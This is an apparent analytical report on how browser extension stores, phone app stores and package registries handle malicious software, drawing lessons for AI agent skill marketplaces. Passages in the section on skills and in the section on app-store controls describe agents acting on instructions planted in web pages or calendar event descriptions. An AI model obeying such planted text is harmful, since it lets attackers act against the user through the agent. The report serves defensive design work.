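Each Chrome extension has a manifest, a file listing its permissions (the browser functions and websites it needs), and Chrome blocks access to all others. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) describes two extensions with identical code, one malicious and one harmless. The harmless one lacked two permissions, so the harmful part of its code couldn't run.

According to *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025), browsers prevent a malicious extension from directly accessing another extension's data or scripts. But an extension with permission to observe web requests can read what the user sends to a website, including passwords. Permissions offer little protection when an extension needs broad access for its advertised purpose. Most users also didn't understand the permission lists on phones.

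Both companies also review extensions. As with skills, an extension can pass review and behave differently afterwards. For *Botnet in the Browser* (2017), researchers submitted two extensions that took commands from a server they ran, and they disconnected the server during the review. Chrome's mostly automated review approved one quickly. Firefox's review, which included a human check, took longer but approved the other.

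Google addressed part of this problem with Manifest V3, a new version of its extension format released in November 2020. Extensions must now include all their code in the package that Google reviews, and can't download more later. Mozilla's policies also prohibit remote code.

If a harmful extension gets through anyway, the browser maker can disable it remotely. Mozilla keeps a blocklist for this purpose. Since version 117, Chrome has used Google's labels for removed extensions to disable malware and warn users about other violations, according to Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*

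### How long harmful extensions stay listed

Hsu and colleagues collected records of extensions that were in the Chrome Web Store between July 2020 and May 2023. Google had removed 10,426 of them for containing malware, and these had about 280 million users in total. That total counts a person once for each of the extensions they had, so the number of people affected is lower.

The malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. One, TeleApp, lasted eight and a half years. Some may have become harmful only later, by downloading new code, so the average could overstate how long Google missed visible malware.

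User ratings gave little warning of the malicious extensions. About half had no ratings, and the rest had a median score of almost 5 out of 5. Google's endorsements can also mislead people. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that one extension in a campaign to steal AI conversations had previously carried Google's "Featured" badge.

Moreno and colleagues followed the store for four years, until March 2024, and estimated that half of malicious extensions survive for at least 282 days. They also found 17,021 extensions still in the store that closely resembled ones Google had removed. Some could be legitimate products that attackers had copied, but the researchers concluded that Google was failing to learn from its earlier decisions. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot extensions that shared the same background code. Google removed three of them, each in a different month.

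More recent reports show that harmful extensions still get into the stores, but they don't measure whether Google has become faster at removing them. In June 2026, TechRepublic's *105K Chrome Installs Linked to Adware and Fake Google Traffic* (2026) covered 152 wallpaper extensions from 38 publisher accounts that secretly collected data. Google had banned large sets of near-identical extensions five years earlier, using wallpapers as its example. In October, Ofonagoro's *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (2026) reported on a group of extensions with 13.4 million installations. ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes a campaign in the Firefox and Edge stores as well as Chrome's, with some extensions active since 2020.

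Remote disabling may not reach everyone either. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, a popular extension with 1.6 million downloads, after researchers found spyware code in it that was switched off by default. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) warned that people who had already installed it were still at risk. Chrome can disable malware remotely, so one possible explanation is that Google had labelled ModHeader as something less serious. Moreno and colleagues found that Google had labelled some nearly identical extensions as malware and others as policy violations.

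### The Cyberhaven hijack

Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from leaking company data. Its Chrome extension can block someone from copying files from an important database into an insecure app, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024).

On 24 December 2024, an attacker sent a phishing email to the public support address for Cyberhaven's browser extension. An employee followed the link to a genuine Google page and authorised an app called "Privacy Policy Extension", which gave the attacker permission to publish in Cyberhaven's name. The employee's account had multi-factor authentication, but Cyberhaven (2024) says that Google never asked for a second proof of identity and that the attacker didn't obtain the employee's password.

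The attacker added malicious code to a clean copy of the extension and uploaded it as version 24.10.4. It passed Google's review, and Chrome then installed it automatically for some of Cyberhaven's customers. The new code downloaded a configuration file that specified which website to target. On the computers Cyberhaven examined, this was always Facebook. When a logged-in user visited the site, the extension copied their access token, cookies and advertising account details and sent them to the attacker.

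*Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024) reports that the malicious code was active from 1:32 am UTC on 25 December until 2:50 am the next day, just over 25 hours. Cyberhaven detected it at 11:54 pm on 25 December and removed the package within an hour, so the code apparently remained active for about two hours after the removal. Cyberhaven notified affected customers at 10:09 am. It also released a clean version, which Chrome installed automatically, as it had the malicious one.

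A customer who had read every line of the extension before installing it would have found nothing wrong. Chrome asks users for approval again when an update needs more powerful permissions, but an extension that monitors company data already has broad access. The ban on remote code wouldn't have stopped the attack either, because the malicious code was in the package and only its settings came from outside.

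Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that the same campaign may have compromised more than 30 other extensions with over 2.6 million users. Cyberhaven accepted some of the blame because several of its developers had permanent access to the store. It also complained that Google gave publishers few security controls and didn't let Cyberhaven sign its own extension. This criticism is fair because the attacker had permission to publish but not the company's signing keys. A store that required Cyberhaven's signature could have rejected the upload.

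Slower updates would have protected some customers but would also delay security fixes. Hsu and colleagues found that half of the extensions that researchers had identified as vulnerable in 2021 were still in the store and still vulnerable two years later.

### When an extension changes owner

An attacker can also buy an extension that people already trust. In June 2020, the developer of The Great Suspender, which saved memory by pausing unused browser tabs, sold it to an undisclosed buyer. The extension had about two million users, and Chrome did not notify them of the sale. The new owner later released a version that could run code from an outside server, and Google removed the extension as malware in February 2021.

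Manifest V3 would have blocked the outside code, but the buyer could have put harmful code in an ordinary update instead. Some attackers build trusted extensions themselves instead of buying them. A group called ShadyPanda ran legitimate extensions for years before using updates to turn them into spyware, according to BGR's *Cyberhackers Just Turned 150 Browser Extensions Into Viruses*. The seven-year campaign infected about 4.3 million Chrome and Edge browsers.

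A publisher's history helps catch repeat offenders. Hsu and colleagues found that developers with at least one malicious extension had published almost five on average. But the history is misleading after a sale, because the new owner inherits the previous owner's good reputation. A store could treat a sale like a new submission, and the browser could ask users whether they still want the extension. Neither measure would help with a hijack like Cyberhaven's, in which the official owner stays the same.

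### Code editors give extensions more access

Extensions for VS Code and the editors based on it usually run with the user's full access to files and programs, and they have no equivalent of Chrome's enforced permissions. Even a colour theme can run harmful code, which a Chrome theme can't do. *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) reports two malicious themes from a group of extensions with thousands of installations across Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX.

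Open VSX is a public extension registry run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. Cursor, Windsurf and other AI code editors use it in place of Microsoft's marketplace, and their users don't necessarily get the same protection. In 2025, attackers uploaded a fake extension for Solidity, a programming language for cryptocurrency contracts. The VS Code team said it removed the copy on Microsoft's marketplace within seconds, but a Cursor user had about $500,000 in cryptocurrency stolen. Snyk advised developers to read an extension's code and keep watching its updates and maintainers, which is again a lot of work for the user.

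In October 2025, attackers used leaked publishing credentials to put malware called GlassWorm into Open VSX. Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) declared the incident closed and argued that bots had inflated the reported figure of 35,800 downloads. Three more infected packages then appeared, according to heise online's *Malware Still Active*.

Another extension, SleepyDuck, was harmless when its publisher uploaded it on 31 October. An update the next day, after 14,000 downloads, made it malicious, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious VSX Extension "SleepyDuck" Uses Ethereum to Keep Its Command Server Alive* (2025).

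Until then, Open VSX had mainly investigated extensions after someone reported them. Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* set out a plan to check for impersonation, leaked passwords and known malicious patterns before publication. Open VSX would monitor new extensions in February 2026 and enforce the checks from March. In August, Mascellino's *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (2026) reported 77 counterfeit extensions, 19 of which collected data about developers' projects and build systems. The checks may have stopped many others, but Open VSX still had a problem with impersonation.

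The closest parallel to the Cyberhaven case occurred in October 2026, when attackers published a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that they used a stolen marketplace credential. Cursor's *Security notice* states that at most 5,000 users were affected.

OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes 66 lines of malicious code placed before the genuine program. The code added the attacker's key to the computer's remote login settings, opened a connection to the attacker's server and set itself to run again after a restart.

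In both cases, attackers had gained the right to publish under a trusted name. Cyberhaven's customers could lose their accounts on any website the extension could reach. But the Cursor attackers could change a computer's remote login settings, which Chrome's sandbox normally prevents an extension from doing. The sandbox therefore limited what Cyberhaven's attackers could do, even though Google's review had failed.

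### The cost to ad blockers

Manifest V3 also restricted some of the most useful extensions. Hsu and colleagues counted five content blockers among the ten most popular Chrome extensions in July 2023. Under the previous format, an ad blocker could inspect each request before it left the browser and decide whether to stop it. Under Manifest V3, most extensions have to give Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking.

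Having Chrome apply the blocking rules can improve privacy, since an ad blocker no longer needs to see every request. But Chrome limits the number and type of rules, so blockers lost some of their more flexible features. The developer of uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker, had to make a less capable "Lite" version. Google earns most of its money from advertising, which made many users suspicious of its motives. Mozilla kept the older method available in Firefox.

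Under Manifest V3, extensions can no longer block requests in the old way, but critics also rightly point out that malicious ones can still observe them, so the restriction does little against spying. Malware authors have also adapted. Outside the wallpaper and new-tab category, 40% of the malicious extensions that Moreno and colleagues examined already used Manifest V3.

The ban on remote code is easier to defend, because without it a reviewer can't know what an extension will run. The harm to ad blockers shows that a platform can remove useful features in the name of security, and that users may have little say in it. But it isn't a good argument against enforced limits in general, because Google could have banned remote code without changing how ad blockers work.

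### What would carry over to skills

A skill that contains scripts resembles a browser extension, and a platform could confine those scripts in much the same way. A skill made only of written instructions is different:

| Browser control | Who enforces it | Effect on a skill made of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Permission list | Browser | Works only if the platform limits what the agent can do |
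| Separation between extensions | Browser | Fails if the agent reads all its skills in one context |
| Ban on remote code | Browser and store | Fails if the agent can read outside text and act on it |
| Review before listing | Store | Can catch obvious attacks, but misses later changes |
| Signature | Browser | Shows who published the files, but not whether they are safe |
| Remote disabling | Browser | Can stop further use, but can't undo what the agent has done |

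Of the protections for browser extensions, the ban on remote code is the hardest to apply to agents. Chrome can refuse to run a downloaded script because it can tell a script from ordinary text. Google's rules also forbid extensions from getting around the ban with an interpreter, a program that carries out commands it receives as data. An agent does roughly what that rule forbids whenever it follows instructions from a web page, as agents using AIR's skill did.

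A permission list could still work, but the platform would have to apply it to the agent as well as to the skill. Suppose a skill for formatting documents declares that it needs only one folder. Its instructions stay in the context after the document is finished and could influence how the agent handles the user's next request to send an email. The platform would have to keep the limit for the rest of the session or start the email task in a new context without the skill's text.

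## App stores: identity checks, review and sandboxing

A program on a desktop computer can usually read all of its user's files. On iPhones and Android phones, each app has private storage that other apps can't open, and has to ask the operating system for access to the camera, contacts or location. Apple and Google combine this sandbox with three other controls: they identify developers, review apps before listing them, and can act against harmful apps that people have already installed.

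### Four controls that cover for each other

Apple's *About App Store security* describes its review as malware scans plus human checks of an app's description, its screenshots and whether it requests sensitive data unnecessarily. Apple also says that the iPhone's built-in protections "aren't engineered to protect against choices a user might be tricked into making". For example, if a torch app asks for the user's contacts and the user agrees, the sandbox lets the app have them. A reviewer can reject the app before any user sees that request. If the reviewer misses the problem, the sandbox still keeps the torch app out of the user's banking app.

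Google Play's review failed to catch malware in CamScanner, a popular Android app for scanning documents. In August 2019, the security company Kaspersky found that the version on Google Play contained a malicious module that could download and run more code. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) reports that CamScanner's developers blamed an advertising kit from another company. The paper also reports that the same malware family, Necro, was on 680,000 of the 12 million Android devices studied, though not all of it came from CamScanner.

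| Control | What it can do | What it did about CamScanner |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Make it harder for a banned developer to return | Little, because the developer was known and apparently hadn't written the malware |
| Review | Stop an app before anyone installs it | Missed the module |
| Sandbox | Limit the harm an installed app can do | Kept the module out of other apps' private files |
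| Removal | Stop new installations and disable existing copies | Google removed the app from its store after Kaspersky's report |

Android also accepts an update only if its signature matches the installed version's. Cyberhaven wanted similar protection for its Chrome extension. A signature check wouldn't have helped with CamScanner, whose own developers released the infected version.

Removing an app from a store doesn't remove it from people's phones. Apple can notify users who downloaded a malicious app. On Android, Google's built-in scanner, Play Protect, can disable the app, whereas other antivirus apps normally have to ask the user to uninstall it. But users can turn Play Protect off, and some developers tell them to. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) examined 20 parental control apps from outside Google Play and found that 17 instructed users to disable Play Protect, which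 detected 13 of the 20 as harmful. Google now prevents people from turning Play Protect off during a phone call, when a scammer might be telling them to.

### How Android changed its permission prompts

Before 2015, Android showed a list of permissions when someone installed an app, and the user had to accept all of them or give up the app. The 2012 study of Android users found that most people ignored the list. In Android 6.0, Google moved sensitive permissions to separate requests that appear when an app needs them. A user who taps a camera button and sees a request for the camera has some idea what it is for, and can refuse and still use the rest of the app. Google also began granting minor permissions, such as internet access, without asking.

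Many users still gave apps permanent access for something they wanted to do once. Android 10 let them share their location with an app only while they were using it. Android 11 added one-time permissions for location, camera and microphone, and began withdrawing permissions from apps that people hadn't opened for months. Since Android 12, users can share an approximate location even if an app asks for an exact one.

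Google reduced the harm that could result when users carelessly granted permissions, but it didn't make them more careful. It also took some decisions away from users, most clearly when it began cancelling old permissions automatically.

Agent platforms already ask for permission at the moment of use, and Claude Code's users still approve more than nine in ten prompts, so asking at that moment isn't enough on its own. A phone app usually asks once for each kind of access, while an agent may ask before every command. The narrower permissions and automatic expiry are the parts of Android's reform most worth copying.

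### What the stores catch and what they miss

In 2025, Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million app submissions and rejected over 2 million, according to its report *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). It also terminated 193,000 developer accounts over suspected fraud. Google says it kept more than 1.75 million apps off Google Play that year and banned over 80,000 developer accounts.

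These are the companies' own figures, and they cover much more than malware. Apple's rejections include 443,000 for privacy violations and 371,000 for spam, copying or misleading users. Neither company estimates how many harmful apps it missed. According to TechSpot's *AI-powered defenses help Google shield Android users*, Google's totals were lower than in 2024, when it rejected 2.36 million apps and blocked 158,000 accounts. Google believes its defences are discouraging attackers, but the totals could also have fallen because attackers got better at avoiding detection.

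Apple also removed nearly 59,000 apps for changing after approval, such as puzzle games or calculators that turned into tools for financial fraud. Even with human reviewers, then, phone apps can change after approval, just as skills and browser extensions can. Apple had over 500 reviewers for about 132,500 submissions a week, according to TechSpot. If they split the work equally, each reviewer would have about nine minutes per submission in an eight-hour day.

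A study by Kotzias and colleagues is more independent, although two of the three researchers worked for the antivirus company NortonLifeLock. They used records from its customers' phones between June and September 2019. They counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, which includes aggressive adware as well as malware. About 0.6% of installations from Google Play were unwanted, compared with an average of 3.2% from other app markets and 3.8% from web downloads.

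Google Play was the safest large source, but it still supplied 67% of all unwanted installations because people got most of their apps there. The gap between Google Play and other markets may be smaller than the fivefold difference suggested by the averages. Other markets supplied 5.7% of all installations and 10.4% of unwanted ones, so their overall rate of unwanted installations was about 2.4 times Google Play's. The averages show a larger gap probably because they give small, dangerous markets as much weight as large ones. Amazon's and Vivo's markets were almost as safe as Google's.

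Google gives a much larger figure. In *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026), who manages Android app safety at Google, reports that the company found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources (those outside an official store) than on Google Play. Forsythe doesn't explain how Google calculated this. The figure counts malware rather than all unwanted apps, so it could be correct without contradicting the 2019 study, but it is weaker evidence because outsiders can't check it.

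Stores eventually remove many harmful apps. *Beyond Google Play* (2018), which compared Google's store with 16 Chinese markets, found that Google had removed over 84% of the potentially malicious apps identified in its store. iPhones are harder for outsiders to study because the sandbox prevents an antivirus app from inspecting the other apps on the phone.

### What gatekeeping costs

A company that decides which apps are safe can also decide which ones can make money. Apple charges developers $99 a year to publish, and for years both stores took up to 30% of many digital sales. Apple also limited how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. In the EU, it allowed them one fixed web address and restricted redirects and tracking, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple announces sweeping App Store changes in the EU*. Apple later loosened these rules. Links to outside payment pages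 can be used for fraud, but restricting them also protected Apple's commission.

The conflict of interest is worse when the store's owner sells a competing app. Apple, for example, runs a music service that doesn't have to pay another company a commission. In March 2024, the European Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for stopping other music services from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions outside the App Store.

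Review can also be unpredictable. In June 2024, Apple rejected UTM SE, which lets people run old computer software on an iPhone, and refused to let other stores distribute it. Apple approved the app the following month. A large developer can survive a month's delay more easily than someone working alone.

Governments have used the stores to censor apps. In 2017, Apple removed virtual private network (VPN) apps, which can bypass internet censorship, from its Chinese store. In October 2025, it removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, at the request of the US Justice Department. The department said the app endangered officers, while the app's developer called it protected speech. Where Apple runs the only store, removing an app keeps nearly all new users from installing it on an iPhone.

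Central control causes both these problems and the lower malware rate. An agent directory could have the same problems if its owner could reject a rival's tool on security grounds, or if a government could demand the removal of a tool for journalists.

### Apple's notarisation

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let people install apps from other sources. Apple has allowed this on iPhones in the EU since March 2024, but it still examines every app. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes this check, called notarisation, as a baseline review for all apps "regardless of their distribution channel". Apple uses automated checks and human review to look for malware, obvious fraud and apps that don't work as promised. It applies stricter standards to apps in its own store.

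Before installing an app, the user sees a sheet with the developer's name, a description and screenshots, which Apple takes from the notarisation process. The rival store decides what to sell and on what terms.

Macs have used a lighter version for longer. Since macOS 10.15, apps from the internet have needed notarisation to open by default, according to Apple's *App security overview*, but developers don't have to sell them through Apple's store. Apple says that alternative distribution on the iPhone brings more malware, fraud and scams even with notarisation. It gives no figures for this and has a commercial reason to discourage people from using other stores.

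Notarisation doesn't fully separate security from control over distribution. In July 2025, the file-sharing app iTorrent disappeared from AltStore PAL, a rival app store in the EU. Weeks later, neither its developer nor the store knew why. heise's *iTorrent* quotes AltStore's Riley Testut as saying it was "really difficult to run an app marketplace when apps simply disappear at random". *Apple Removes iTorrent App from Alternative EU iOS Marketplace Citing Sanctions Compliance*, by pabs3, reports that Apple had revoked the developer's right to distribute apps in any alternative store and eventually cited government sanctions.

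Apple has to obey sanctions law, so its reason may have been sound. But sanctions have nothing to do with whether an app is malware, and Apple should have given the developer an explanation at once. Apple's *Mediation in the EU under the DMA* says EU developers can request outside mediation if they think Apple has misapplied its terms, including in notarisation. A small developer may still lose most of its users while waiting for the outcome.

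### Google's developer verification

Google checks developers' identities rather than their apps when people install from outside its store. Developers prove their identity to Google and register each app. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, reports that the rules took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, where they cover seven app stores, including Google's, Samsung's and Xiaomi's.

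From January 2027, Google will extend its developer verification requirement to every country and, over several months, to every source of apps, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installations. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government ID.

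People can still install unregistered apps from a computer with Android's developer tools, or on the phone through Google's "advanced flow". To use it, they turn on an option in the developer settings, confirm their identity, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

The waiting period is well designed for one scam, in which a caller frightens someone into installing a fake banking app. A day's delay gives the victim time to hang up and ask somebody, whereas another warning might not help a person being coached through every screen. The wait is a nuisance for experienced users, though they only have to go through it once if they choose the indefinite option. In an Android Authority poll, 82% of respondents said the process was excessive or made Android less open. The site's readers aren't typical phone users, but they are the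 people most likely to need the process.

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rules, argues that checking a developer's ID doesn't make code safer and that dissidents may be unable to register safely. It also points out that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change without updating Android, so users depend on Google to keep that option available. The campaign's claim that Google will block every unregistered app with "no opt-out" is wrong, since the same page describes the advanced flow.

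Google's registration rules are especially awkward for F-Droid, a non-profit store for open-source apps. F-Droid builds apps from their published source code, so users can be confident that an app matches its code no matter who wrote it, according to heise's *F-Droid*. F-Droid says it can't force volunteer developers to register with Google, and that it can't register the apps itself because this would "effectively seize exclusive distribution rights" from their authors. Google has published a guide to registering apps in open-source catalogues, but it won't help if an app's author has abandoned it or refuses to register.

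An identity check also wouldn't have stopped CamScanner. Identity checks mainly help by making it harder for a banned developer to return under another name. One company in the 2019 study used at least six accounts on Google Play, so banning one would have left the others. *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025) cites a finding by Fuqi and colleagues that over 73% of developers who lost an app from Apple's store eventually lost all their apps. Not every removal was for malware, but a developer's record still seems to be useful evidence.

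The best argument for F-Droid is that it provides proof that an app matches its public source code. Google could accept such proof from a store in place of the author's ID, though neither shows that the code is harmless.

### What carries over to agents

Agent marketplaces could copy the identity check fairly easily, and the ClawHub account with 314 malicious skills shows why they might want to. A marketplace could let unverified publishers share a skill with a few dozen users, as Google does for hobbyists, and ask for identification before wider distribution. This would still let people experiment while limiting the damage a disposable account could do.

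Notarisation would suit local MCP servers and skills that contain scripts, but like any review, it would offer less protection with remote servers. Several marketplaces could rely on the same check and still compete over which tools they list. The organisation running the check would need to publish its reasons for refusing a tool, particularly if it sold its own agent.

Sandboxing is the hardest app store control for agent platforms to copy. On a phone, a calendar app can't run commands or read the user's email, so a malicious invitation can do little harm. But someone who asks an agent to sort out their calendar may want it to read an email about a meeting, move the event and write to the guests, and an agent confined to the calendar couldn't do all of that.

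Android makes an exception to sandboxing for accessibility services, which let an app read the screen and press buttons in other apps. Blind users need this access for screen readers, but malware uses it to steal from banking apps. Google can't remove the feature without harming the people who depend on it, so it restricts which apps can use it. For example, Play Protect can block an app downloaded from a browser or messaging service if it requests such sensitive permissions. Most agents need similarly broad access for ordinary work, so an agent platform can't treat it as a rare exception.

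Platforms could still follow the example of Android, which lets users give an app only their approximate location. An agent that only needs to find a free hour could receive the times when the user is busy, without event titles or descriptions. It would learn less about the user, and an attacker's instructions in an event description would never reach the model. When a request requires the full text, the platform could grant access for that task and withdraw it afterwards.

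## Package registries: open publication and later removal

Programmers usually build on packages, which are pieces of reusable code downloaded from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI (the Python Package Index) for Python. Anyone with an account can publish a package on either registry without prior review, and the operators remove malware after someone finds it. ClawHub started in much the same way. Many local MCP servers are npm or PyPI packages, so agent users already depend on how well these registries work.

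For sixteen years, npm let packages run scripts during installation with the developer's privileges, so harmful code could start before the developer had used the package. Packages also bring in other packages, called dependencies, which can have dependencies of their own. Modern applications contain hundreds of them, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), a joint statement by registry operators. A developer chooses a few of these and has probably never heard of the rest.

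For a long time, registries left developers to judge the packages they installed, partly because the registries had nobody else to do it. When the Python Software Foundation (2017) announced a $170,000 grant for PyPI, the foundation had no paid staff working on the registry and relied on volunteers to be on call.

### A maintainer gives a package away

In 2018, a stranger called right9ctrl made several useful contributions to event-stream, a popular npm package. The original author came to trust right9ctrl and handed over ownership, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*. In September, the new owner released a version that added a dependency called flatmap-stream.

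npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* explains how the attack worked. The new dependency contained encrypted code, and the key was the description of one particular program, a Bitcoin wallet called Copay. On anyone else's computer the code did nothing, so other developers' tests could not reveal it. When Copay's developers built their app, the code copied itself into the app. It then looked for customers with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and stole their keys. Copay released several infected versions.

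According to Snyk, nobody noticed for two and a half months, until a user reported a strange-looking dependency on 20 November. npm's security team heard about it on 26 November and removed the malicious packages.

Copay's developers could in principle have found the malicious code, but they would have had to decrypt a file disguised as test data inside a dependency of a dependency. Their customers, whose money was at risk, had not installed anything from npm and had no say in which packages Copay used.

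### From single packages to worms

In September 2025, attackers used a phishing campaign to put malware into 18 packages maintained by one developer, Josh Junon. Together, the packages had over 2.5 billion downloads a week, according to Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. The same month, a worm (self-spreading malware) called Shai-Hulud stole credentials from developers who installed an infected package, then used them to publish infected versions of those developers' own packages.

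The Shai-Hulud worm infected 195 npm packages across more than 500 malicious versions, according to Briefly. Help Net Security's *After Shai-Hulud, GitHub tightens npm publishing security* reports over 500 infected packages, possibly because some accounts count each version separately. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs npm, removed the packages and blocked new uploads that contained known signs of the worm.

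Larger worms followed in 2026. ChainDrop began on 4 August, when attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that the worm reached more than 430 packages with a combined two billion installations a month. That total reflects the packages' normal popularity, not the number of infected computers, and it counts many installations more than once because some of the packages depend on each other. By the same measure, Junon's 18 packages were several times more popular.

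ChainDrop also affected agent users directly. Microsoft found that the worm could add files to the Claude and VS Code settings in a developer's repositories, so that opening the project later would restart the worm. A colleague who accepted the trust prompt for a familiar project could be infected too.

Worms weaken the argument for leaving responsibility with the person who installs a package, because the harm extends beyond that person. A worm that infects one developer can spread to everyone who uses that developer's packages. The registries have therefore had good reason to impose protections that developers might not choose for themselves.

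### Making it harder to publish under a stolen name

PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the beginning of 2024. This stops a thief who has only a password. PyPI reported that phishers still got into four accounts in 2025 and published two malicious releases. They used a fake site that passed each victim's password and one-time code to PyPI. A hardware key would have prevented this, because it responds only to the genuine web address. By the end of 2025, more than 52% of PyPI's active users had a login method that resists phishing.

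npm has moved more slowly. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports that it began phasing out publishing tokens that bypass two-factor login only in July 2026. A token is a credential that lets software publish without a person logging in, and worms look for tokens because they often remain valid for months.

Trusted publishing removes the need for such tokens. The registry recognises the project's build system and gives it a credential that soon expires, so a thief who copies it has little time to use it. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 of its projects use this method, and that it accounted for over 20% of uploads in 2025. heise's *After major npm attack* explains that GitHub had planned to let trusted publishing spread on npm at its own pace, but decided to move faster because of the attacks.

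Both registries also support signed records of origin, which identify the build system and source code used to produce a package. npm introduced them in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). On PyPI, 17% of uploads in 2025 included one. Most publishers need no extra steps, because trusted publishing through GitHub's standard tool creates the record by default.

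In March 2026, attackers used a stolen npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular package for web requests. Those versions lacked a record of origin, which helped expose the attack. ChainDrop's attackers put their code into keyv's official repository and let the project's own build system publish it. The infected versions therefore had valid records, which did not expose the attack. As the security company StepSecurity says of such a record, "It cannot prove the commit was authorized." Later in the same ChainDrop campaign, the worm often published directly with stolen tokens. Microsoft found that many of those versions matched no change in the public source code, so checking their origin could have caught them.

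npm added an option in May 2026 that might have stopped the first infected versions of keyv. With staged publishing, a release waits until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login, so control of the GitHub account alone isn't enough. Maintainers have to turn it on. npm also now freezes publishing for 72 hours when the owner of an important account changes their email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to object.

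### How quickly registries remove malware

GitHub scans every new version on npm, but a person confirms each detection before GitHub acts. Developers publish more than 30,000 packages a day, so automatically blocking 1% of them by mistake would disrupt about 300 legitimate releases. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that four releases containing a version of Shai-Hulud that researchers had already documented passed the scans in September 2026.

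PyPI relies more on outside researchers and users. It handled 66% of malware reports within four hours in 2025, and 92% within a day. When enough trusted reporters flag a package, PyPI quarantines it automatically, which blocks further downloads while staff investigate.

A malicious version of a popular package can be downloaded many times even if the registry acts within a few hours. In March 2026, attackers used a leaked token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects software to many language models. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the malware after 2 hours 32 minutes. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded it over 119,000 times. PyPI's automatic system took longer, 3 hours 42 minutes, to quarantine Telnyx, another package attacked in the same campaign.

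Registries can take far longer to find malware in obscure packages. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that began in August 2023 and became known only this October.

PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which prevents attackers from adding malicious files to versions that people have trusted for years. Before making the change, PyPI checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found only 56 that had recently relied on adding files late, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026).

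### Lockfiles and waiting periods

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, with a fingerprint of its contents. The installer refuses anything different until the developer updates the file. Many LiteLLM users install it without a lockfile. It is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, which would be roughly 258,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads in that time were 46% of that number. PyPI estimates the share at 40–50% and concludes that these installations were fetching the latest version.

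Most of the other installations presumably specified an older version and were safe. But a lockfile doesn't protect someone who creates or updates it while the malicious version is available.

A waiting period addresses that problem by ignoring any version newer than, say, three days. The known timings give a rough idea of what it would stop:

| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | Would a three-day wait have helped? |
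|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | About 20 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| event-stream, 2018 | Two and a half months | No |
| Campaign described by Arghire | Up to three years | Probably not |

Researchers found the malware in TanStack, a set of web development tools, quickly, partly because it broke the project's tests. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack's maintainers think it might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. Attackers could also respond to waiting periods by making their code lie dormant for a week. If everyone waits, fewer users will report problems on the first day, although security companies can scan new packages without waiting for victims.

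*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 of them, about 9%, turned on its optional waiting period in the first ten months, and most of those chose seven days. More than half of the projects that adopted it purely for security did so after an automatic checker warned them. The researchers did not measure whether waiting prevented any attacks.

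In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot, with an exception for security fixes. The change should reach far more projects than the earlier option did. But it covers only updates Dependabot proposes, so a developer who installs a package by hand still gets the newest version. npm has its own waiting period, but it is off by default. According to the technical blogger Robert, pnpm, a rival installer for the same packages, has required a 24-hour wait since April.

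### Turning off installation scripts

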